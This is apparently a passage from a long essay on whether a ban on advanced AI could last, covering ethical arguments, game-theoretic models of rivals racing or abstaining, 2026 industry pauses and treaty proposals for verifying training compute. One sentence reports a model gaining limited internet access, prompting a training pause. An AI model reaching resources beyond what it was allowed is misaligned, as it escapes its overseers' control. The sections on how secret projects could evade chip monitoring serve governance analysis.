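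On 30 October the Pope spoke to AI researchers at a Vatican meeting that the Future of Life Institute had helped to organize. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* lists the institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, among those taking part. In the address, Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, drew on the encyclical to make five points:

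- The future of AI is not predetermined, so people have a responsibility to guide its applications, change them and, when necessary, refuse them.
- Machines are tools, and giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility.
- Decisions about life, liberty and the use of force must remain under effective human control. The Pope urged states to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.
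- AI should serve the common good, and everyone should share fairly in its benefits.
- The most urgent need is for institutions, especially international ones, that can put known ethical principles into practice.

The Pope asked people to refuse particular applications and ban one class of weapon, not to give up AI altogether, and in his fourth point he assumes that they will go on developing it. He came closest to calling for abstention when he said that a reliable system serving people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. A Catholic could reasonably cite that sentence against building superintelligence today. The argument would rest on caution, not on a prohibition of thinking machines as such, so it would lose its force if someone showed that the system was controllable.

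### The interests of rulers and workers

A ban could come from self-interest rather than principle. In one version of the reflection route, Cappelen and colleagues imagine decision-makers who realize that ever more powerful AI could upset an order that favours them, and who ban it to entrench their own authority. A ruling group with this motive would have the means to enforce a ban at home and would not have to persuade the public.

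But this motive lasts only as long as the regime. If a revolution or a lost war removes the rulers, their successors have no stake in the ban and may see it as one of the abuses they came to end. The rulers may also change their minds while still in power, because AI that could watch the population or win a war would protect their position better than a ban. They would then have a selfish reason to build AI in secret while forbidding it to everyone else.

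Workers have a similar interest, which is the basis of Sterri and Skjelbred's alternative to the accident route. They expect that if AI takes over many jobs quickly, retraining will lag behind and some workers will give up on it, since AI might take over the new job before they have learned it. Their anger could mobilize unions, as the mechanization of textile work mobilized the Luddites, and owners of threatened small businesses might join. Labour movements already have members in many countries and could press several governments at once for an enforceable ban on frontier research. Mass unemployment is also much harder than an accident to dismiss as a fixable fault.

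The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If the losses are gradual, workers find other jobs, governments calm discontent with small concessions, and people who lose out blame themselves for not keeping up. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore accept that in the short run it might make sense to speed up automation and to oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

They admit that this is ethically dubious, but consider it less so than exploiting accidents, because people generally accept that firms may replace workers with machines. The practical risks are at least as serious. Mass unemployment among educated people could increase the number willing to misuse AI. It could also bring authoritarian governments to power and make the necessary cooperation between states less likely, or raise the danger of war. The strategy could also discredit the campaigners, since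 workers would have little reason to trust people who had helped put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some members of the AI safety movement could hasten automation while others organized the response, but they leave open whether anyone could coordinate this without the public finding out.

The backlash might also come too late if companies develop dangerous systems before ordinary businesses have adopted the earlier ones. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will keep paying for research only if products sell along the way, so mass automation should come before the dangerous systems. That seems plausible for companies that depend on revenue, but a government building AI for military use would not need customers.

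Even if the plan succeeded, the motive would probably not last. Once a ban had stopped the job losses, the next generation would grow up without the grievance that led to the ban, and over a few centuries the economy might change so much that a movement of wage workers no longer existed. Sterri and Skjelbred count temporary moratoria as bans, and in their best case research on making AI safe continues until people can lift the ban, so they are not really asking for a permanent one.

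### Whether abstaining for good would itself be a catastrophe

The motive for renouncing AI would also have to survive the argument that giving it up permanently would itself be a disaster. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. One of his four kinds of existential catastrophe is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the highest possible. If reaching maturity requires AI, a civilization that gave up advanced AI forever could live in peace and comfort for a million years and still fall into this category.

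In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He counts renouncing all further technological progress as such a catastrophe, even if people chose it willingly, because natural disasters would eventually destroy that world. He estimates the total natural risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the cumulative risk is about 1% over 10,000 years and 63% over a million. This argument is weaker against a ban on AI alone, because a civilization without advanced AI could still learn to deflect asteroids and perhaps to settle other planets.

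How much these arguments should count against a ban depends on how good life without advanced AI could be. Suppose that a future in which AI goes well has a value of 1, a future in which it destroys humanity has a value of 0, and a future of permanent abstention has a value of a. If building AI carries a probability p of destruction, abstaining is better on average when

a > 1 − p.

Someone who thinks life without AI could be 80% as good as life with it should abstain if the risk is above 20%. Someone who considers trillions of future lives across the galaxy, and thinks life without AI would be only 1% as good, should build it unless the risk is above 99%. These two people could agree about every technical question and still disagree about the ban.

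For a utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, a ban on AI that nobody could ever lift would be among the worst possible outcomes, but a very long delay could be acceptable. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, on this view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The universe will have usable resources for billions of years, so starting late would lose only a small share of them. A pause of 10,000 years could therefore be well worthwhile for a utilitarian if it made AI even slightly safer.

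Critics reject the measure itself. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that defining catastrophe by unrealized technological potential builds an unusual set of values into what looks like a neutral study of risk. Many philosophers also hold that people who never exist lose nothing, so the absence of a galactic population is not a misfortune for anyone. G. A. Cohen argues in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Applied to humanity, this would allow people to decline a better future because they are attached to what they already have. McKibben's view is similar. On any of these views, *a* could be near 1, or the comparison might make no sense.

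Even if these replies are right, a person who cares only about people who actually live must still weigh the deaths from diseases that AI could have cured against abstention. Those deaths would recur in every generation, whereas the lost galactic future matters only to those who accept Bostrom's way of counting.

The disagreement also affects how founders could make a ban last. People who share Ord's concern could support a ban as a long pause if each generation can repeal it, because humanity keeps its potential for as long as repeal remains possible. But they would have a reason to oppose the ban from the beginning if its founders tried to make it irrevocable to protect it from their descendants' changing motives.

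## Why rivals break a shared ban, and when they would keep it

A faction that wants a ban on advanced AI to last can still break it, because it has to guess what its rivals will do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that guess matters.

### The abstention game

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to build advanced AI or abstain. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff followed by B's, in arbitrary units.

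| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B abstains, A gets 5 by building and 3 by abstaining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by abstaining. A does better by building in both cases, and so does B. So both build and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had abstained. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to abstain does not solve it, because each state would still gain by breaking it.

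States that coexist for centuries face this choice again and again, so they can punish each other. Suppose both abstain until one of them builds, after which both build for ever. Call the payoff for building alone T (5), the payoff when both abstain R (3) and the payoff when both build P (1). Let δ be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Abstaining for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Building brings T this year and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Abstaining is at least as good if

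δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A state that cares at least half as much about next year as about this year has enough reason to keep the ban if it expects its rival to do the same.

That standard is easy to meet, but it assumes the rival notices a breach within a year. If noticing takes L years, the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 0.5. A state with a δ of 0.95 would keep the ban only if its rival would notice a breach within about 13 years, and a state with a δ of 0.9 only if its rival would notice within about six and a half. A ruler who expects to lose office soon may have a much lower δ than the country does.

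Threatening to end the ban if anyone breaks it also means that a false alarm could end it. If there were a 1% chance each year of such a false alarm, the ban would have a 50% chance of ending within about 69 years, even if nobody cheated. A more forgiving rule would survive false alarms better but deter real breaches less.

Whether states keep a ban also depends on how long they expect it to last. If both states knew that the ban would end in a particular year, neither could punish a breach in that final year, so both would build AI then. The threat of punishment would therefore no longer deter a breach the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. A belief that the ban will fail at some unknown date has a similar but weaker effect, because it lowers the value each state puts on future cooperation. States that accept the statistical argument that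 bans must fail could therefore become more likely to break one.

### When one breach is final

Repetition protects the ban only if the victim of a breach can retaliate. If the first state to build advanced AI gains lasting dominance, it receives T every year and no other state can punish it. Building is then worth T/(1 − δ) and abstaining R/(1 − δ), so building is better for any value of δ because T is larger than R. A more patient state gains even more by building, since it places more value on future years of dominance.

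The chance of failure could still deter a breach. Let q be the chance that others stop a breach before it succeeds, and suppose a failed attempt leaves everyone with P from then on. Abstaining is at least as good if q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is again 0.5. But lasting dominance might be worth far more than 5. If it were worth 100, q would have to be at least 98%. Harsher penalties would lower that figure. If a failed attempt left the builder with −50, for example because others destroyed its data centres and cut off its trade, q would only have to be 65%.

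A single breach might not give the country that broke the ban a permanent advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not turn that lead into lasting dominance. Advanced AI might be different if it could quickly improve itself or disable a rival's defences, but a lead of a few months might also be worth very little. The ban is more likely to fail if governments believe that the first to build advanced AI wins everything, even if they are wrong.

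### When building could ruin the builder

The game so far assumes that a state benefits from building alone. Many people who want a ban think that advanced AI could destroy its makers along with everyone else, which would change the payoffs. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Grace (2022) works through an example in which a state loses one unit by building and takes ten from its rival if it builds alone. If either state builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both lose ten units. The expected payoffs are as follows.

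| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now A does best by copying B. If B abstains, A should abstain too (0 is better than −1), and if B builds, A should build (−6 is better than −10). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each will wait for the stag if he trusts the other to wait. A ban in this game needs trust but no punishment, because nobody wants to break it while others keep it. With Grace's payoffs, A should abstain only if it thinks B is at least 80% likely to abstain.

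How much A must trust B depends on the danger. If p is the chance of catastrophe, A should abstain when the chance that B abstains is at least 0.9/p − 1. Below a p of 45%, no amount of trust is enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. At 60%, A should abstain if B is at least 50% likely to abstain. Above 90%, A should abstain even if B is certain to build. Grace notes that the payoffs are made up, and that the harm from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the game would stop being a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of about 8%, and a 10% risk would require the same 80% trust as before.

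Trust is harder to establish among more factions. If there are ten, and a single builder can do all the damage, each faction has to believe that the other nine will all abstain. To be 80% sure of that, a faction must be almost 98% sure of each of the others, assuming they decide independently.

Each faction also acts on its own estimate of the danger. A faction that puts the risk at 2% is in a prisoner's dilemma even if all its rivals are in a stag hunt, so the most optimistic faction may decide the outcome, as in the unilateralist's curse. Progress in making AI safe could therefore undermine a permanent ban by lowering the risk enough to turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. The ban itself may have a similar effect, because a faction that builds in secret while everyone else abstains faces no competition and can take more time over precautions.

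*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build advanced AI first is not in a country's own interest, because it adds to the risks, its benefits may be smaller than they look, and it makes rivals more likely to race too. People who favor racing usually assume that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, which the paper disputes.

### Trust between companies

The leaders of two AI companies have described their situation as something close to a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

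In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why it is hard for rivals to coordinate on stopping development of a dangerous technology. In their model, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Further development raises a firm's profits, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, neither goes beyond the point where the disaster risk outweighs the growth in profit.

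The result changes when a firm learns of its rival's decision only after a delay and suspects that the rival might never stop. Fudenberg and Koh examine a case in which the danger is high enough from the outset that each firm would stop if the other did. If trust is low, the firms always race until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. If trust is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Learning about a rival's decision faster does not always help, because each firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

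A second model, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that AI itself can advance, and disaster becomes possible once AI gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If the hazard is constant once AI is ahead, there are three outcomes for firms that start level with safety research:

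- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or hold back, depending on what they expect of each other.
- Above (1 − g)α, they can hold back, and racing regardless of what happens is no longer stable.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In this model, rivals who hold back let AI advance only as fast as safety research does, so they still get some growth. A permanent ban would stop AI from advancing and end that growth, which corresponds to a g close to zero. The cutoffs would then be almost 1 and almost 2, so rivals would have to face about twice as much danger to keep a permanent ban as to keep advancing together at half speed.

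Secrecy makes restraint harder still. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races at full speed. When the hazard is in the intermediate range, firms can sustain restraint only if L is short enough, but when the hazard is high enough, they can sustain it for any L.

### If the ban collapses into a race

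The danger of building AI would also depend on how many others are building it. The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

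A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level, μ/(en), or full safety if μ/(en) is more than 1. Adding teams (n) or making them more hostile to each other (e) makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

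| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because it lets teams see when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows it is weak can make up for it by taking fewer precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to do the same. Teams that know nothing are always safest in the model, but whether it is worse for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. If skill and enmity both matter little, knowing everyone's can be safer.

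Lower enmity reduces the danger in all three cases. With five teams that know nothing, halving e cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. Then the weak teams take the chances, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With a μ of 4 and an e of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

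Armstrong and colleagues warn that knowing how strong a rival is can intensify a race. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy undermines restraint is compatible with this warning because it concerns a different kind of information. In their model, knowing that a rival has stopped can prevent a race. Proving that nobody is building, without revealing how quickly each faction could start, would therefore help a ban.

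The 2013 model gives factions no option to decline to build AI, so it does not show whether a ban would hold. It does suggest that a failed ban would be more dangerous if more factions were able to build. That danger should encourage careful factions to keep the ban, but a faction that expects others to break it anyway has a reason to start early.

### Selection by competition

Rivalry can spread a technology even if nobody calculates the gains and losses, because people copy those who do well, and groups that fall behind lose wealth or territory. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a historical version of this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. He was responding to a common saying among historians of technology, that a new tool merely opens a door, and he said that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

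Dafoe describes several levels of selection. A small community can choose its tools according to its own values, but if it wants its way of life to last and spread, it has to compete economically for resources. Military competition is the next level up, and it may be absent for centuries and then return. One of Dafoe's examples is Britain's local power companies, which arguably suited the country's idea of democracy but were replaced by a national grid when they became too expensive. Competition can also force a change before a defeat, because a government will adopt a weapon if it fears losing a war.

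If this is right, a ban on AI lasts only until some group ignores it and becomes strong enough to impose its will on the rest. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined and that the world now shares much more of its culture, both of which could weaken the competitive pressure. His doctoral work also ranked environmental selection above military and economic selection, because a society can outcompete all its neighbours and still destroy the conditions it depends on. Advanced AI could have both effects. But selection removes a dangerous practice only if people who did without it survive, and an AI catastrophe might leave no survivors.

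*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to illustrate, on a small scale, selection working in opposite directions. The simulation models how people use AI, not whether they ban it. It compares people who use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, with people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result.

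In the simulation, everyone tries to learn from the most skilled person around. Most end up slightly less skilled than that person, but a few end up better by chance, and they raise the whole group's skill. Using AI reduces the average error but makes the results more alike, so fewer people surpass the person they learn from. Both effects are stronger when people use AI as a substitute than when they use it as a complement. In one comparison, those who used it as a substitute were ahead at first, but those who used it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations.

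People also copy the AI habits of anyone who seems to be doing better. In a population where everyone mixes freely, substitution takes over because each person who adopts it gets rewards sooner, even though it slows the whole population down. Under the standard settings, people who use no AI lose out to both kinds of user.

The outcome changed when Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups and had them copy mainly members of their own group. When 85% of contacts were within the group, complementary use spread to all three groups, because the groups that practised it eventually became more skilled and others imitated them. In a wider set of runs with other settings, it spread to all three only when more than about 90% of contacts were within the group. Light use also had to preserve enough variety to give its group a long-term advantage.

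In the simulations, restraint survived where groups were fairly closed and where it eventually benefited the groups that practiced it. A strict religious community or an isolated country might meet the first condition. A ban on advanced AI is much less likely to meet the second, unless AI harms the societies that build it. The simulated groups influence one another only through imitation, so a group can't be invaded while it is slowly pulling ahead. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model has little direct empirical support.

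Grace had already argued that competition doesn't make technologies inevitable, because people make real choices about technology and the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, yet nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. Countries with very different cultures have also held back from altering human genes, even though they had no treaty between them and doing so might have made them more competitive.

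Grace argues that coordination often needs no agreement. Even people who find Victorian clothes more beautiful than modern ones rarely wear them in the street, because it would look odd. Such habits could help in a stag hunt, where a faction will abstain from building AI if it is confident that others will too. They would help less in a prisoner's dilemma, because a faction building AI in secret need not care how it looks.

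Grace also built a simple model in which racing is a mistake even against a rival who is already racing. The model assumes that unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of permanently locking in a mediocre future. The rival does no safety work, but half of yours also makes the rival's AI safer. You do best to put everything into safety, even though that gives up any chance of finishing first. Grace says the answer changes easily with the assumptions.

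Dafoe and Grace are partly talking about different spans of time. An 11-year delay to penicillin shows that people can leave a valuable technology alone for a while, but competition could still decide in the end, as Dafoe claims. His argument is stronger over thousands of years, unless the rivals merge under one government or the technology actually ruins those who use it. Grace's is stronger for the coming decades, when a shared belief that AI is dangerous could be enough to stop people building it.

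### Restraint in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown in AI development. In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. They all asked for a slower pace rather than for giving up AI.

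OpenAI paused some of its work twice that year, briefly and on its own. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. These pauses show that a company will stop briefly when its own safeguards fail. They give little evidence of whether it would abstain while competitors moved ahead, because a rival is unlikely to take the lead in AI in 11 days.

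After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling incidents that involve AI, although Wu (2026) reported no major breakthroughs in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. The White House expected a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. That month, in Shenzhen, presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should remain involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither government explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

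None of these commitments limits what either country may build. Whether they could lead to a limit depends partly on what the two governments think would happen if they built advanced AI. If both believe that it could ruin its builder, a channel for asking about a suspicious project could stop one of them from starting its own out of fear. If either believes that it could build advanced AI safely and win, talking will not remove the temptation to build, and the other would need a way to detect the project in time.

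## Detecting breaches as AI becomes cheaper to build

People running a secret AI project can hide their ideas much more easily than their hardware. The methods fit in a few papers and the finished model on a few disks. But training one of the most capable models of its time has so far taken thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. The chips cost around $30,000 each, a large cluster of them draws as much electricity as a town, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's supply. Most current proposals for limiting AI therefore have inspectors track chips and watch data centres.

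This works only as long as advanced AI needs that much hardware. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws in several countries were based on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger training runs. By then, companies were also starting to get gains by letting trained models reason for longer before answering.

### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is one of the most detailed proposals. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work, and sets out a treaty article by article. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections. If the United States stopped alone, MIRI's researchers expect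 a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without making others stop, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

The central limits apply to training compute.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
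| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

When the draft appeared, developers had already exceeded its main limit on the number of operations used to train a model. Training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The draft would let people keep using such models but not train new ones with that many operations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit ability directly, but nobody can measure a model's ability before training it, so they chose a low number of operations and described it as a guess.

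A developer whose training run fell between the two main limits would have to show inspectors all the code and data. The inspectors would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and could demand copies of the partly trained model or halt the run. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They would track new chips from the factory. The draft bars anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cheat would need far more hardware than anyone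 could legally keep unmonitored. The draft also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, to stop people from splitting one large run among many small sites.

Limiting hardware would not be enough if researchers kept finding better methods. The draft therefore bans research that advances frontier AI or undermines the inspections, and exempts work on safe, narrow applications. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence.

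If somebody broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Accusers would not have to prove intent, because under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them.

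The proposal is to pause development, possibly for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving safety problems. Its drafters concede that the pause could fail earlier because of a country that never joined or a secret project in a member country. They also expect that leaders who suspected a secret project might weigh that risk against cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Inspections therefore have to reassure honest members that others are complying, as well as detect violations.

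### Finding out what a chip is doing

A data centre that answers customers' questions can look much like one that is training a forbidden model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early way to tell them apart. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a copy of the weights (the numbers that make up a model) held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records of each training run that were detailed enough to prove the run had produced those weights. An inspector could later check the copies against these records, and a copy that matched no declared run would suggest cheating. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. The scheme would protect developers' trade secrets and would not affect consumer devices.

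Tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready yet. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to halt training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking on them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, so the tools matter most for a mild ban that keeps today's AI in use. Under a ban on all machine learning, inspectors would only have to confirm that the data centres stayed shut.

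Checking partial limits is much harder. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) examines a scheme in which AI companies report how they divide their computing power between research and other work. It finds that basic reporting would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size may be acceptable if the goal is to slow research down. But if a company with a million H100s could hide what 6% of them were doing, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in less than three weeks at full speed.

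Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that somebody could also get round nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research by doing the forbidden work on hardware that nobody monitors effectively. Small amounts of such hardware are harmless only if building advanced AI takes a large amount.

### How fast the hardware requirement is falling

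Developers have needed less hardware each year to reach a given level of AI ability, because algorithms have become more efficient, and chips have also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an assessment of inspection methods, uses estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year and that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Together, these gains cut the cost of a given ability nearly fourfold a year. To detect a project of the same ability, inspectors would have to monitor more hardware each year or monitor a great deal from the start.

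Estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms range from about 1.6-fold to sixfold. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training an image classifier to the standard of AlexNet, a leading system of 2012, took 44 times fewer operations by 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a tenfold gain every two to five years in several fields, or 1.6-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests of AI models into a single scale of ability and put the gain at about sixfold a year.

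Frontier models have also turned out to need less compute than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic once supported 10^26 as a starting point for regulation. Since June it has recommended 10^25, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

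*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for most treaties that rely on verifying compute. One commenter replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more, and that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. Another thought the disclosure meant that secret projects were easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

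Regulators could measure something other than operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan replied that later training can add a lot of ability without changing that number. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Anthropic would combine tests of finished models with other evidence and let independent evaluators into the laboratories. That could work for companies that cooperate, but people running a secret project would not let anyone test their models.

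### From data centres to a single device

A simple calculation shows what these rates could do to a ban. Imagine a device that performs 10^14 operations a second, about a tenth of the speed of an H100 and within the range of a good gaming card. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the device can perform about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year. A task that takes 10^26 operations is about 32,000 times too large for it. If better algorithms reduce the requirement by a factor g each year, the device can do the task in one year's work after

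t = ln(32,000) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For sixfold gains t is about 6 years, and for 1.5-fold gains it is about 26. The table adds slower rates, and also the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, which starts out only 200 times too slow.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until one device is enough |
|---|---|---|
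| Sixfold | 3 | 6 |
| Threefold | 5 | 9 |
| 1.5-fold | 13 | 26 |
| 10% | 56 | 109 |
| Doubling every century | 760 | 1,500 |
| Doubling every 1,000 years | 7,600 | 15,000 |

The first rows are not forecasts for a world with a ban, because the sixfold rate comes from a world in which companies spend billions of dollars on research and test new ideas on enormous clusters. A ban on research would take away the money, most of the researchers and the large experiments, which should slow progress a great deal. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, by one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Researchers working alone and in secret would probably find such improvements less often and would have trouble testing them.

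The calculation also assumes that a method which saves compute in a data centre saves as much on a small machine. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help little in small training runs, or even do harm. In one example, with invented numbers, a design saves about 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Part of the measured progress would therefore be useless to somebody with one device. Memory is also an obstacle because a gaming card can hold only a small part of a large model at a time.

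There may also be a physical minimum to the number of operations needed to learn a given ability, though nobody knows what it is. The human brain gives a rough idea. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, judged that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, with a plausible range of several powers of ten. Thirty years at that rate comes to about 10^24 operations. If advanced AI could never take fewer than that, the single device would need more than 300 years and would never be a threat, but the 16 H100s would still need only two. The true minimum could be much lower, because engineers might find a better way to learn than evolution did, or higher, because a child's brain starts with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce.

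The danger to a ban depends on how much research continues. Over a century, cutting the yearly gain in efficiency from sixfold to a few per cent would keep advanced AI out of reach of a single device, and might keep it out of reach of a small cluster. Over 10,000 years, even that would not be enough. Unless efficiency reached a limit, it would have to double less than once every 670 years to keep advanced AI beyond a single device for that long. Related fields such as statistics and neuroscience could produce that much progress by accident. As advanced AI came within reach of more people, the yearly chance that somebody broke the ban would also rise, which drastically shortened a ban's life in the earlier model.

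Once people could build AI on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to watch everyone who owned one. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether that is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were, so their draft restricts research as well as chips.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on permanence

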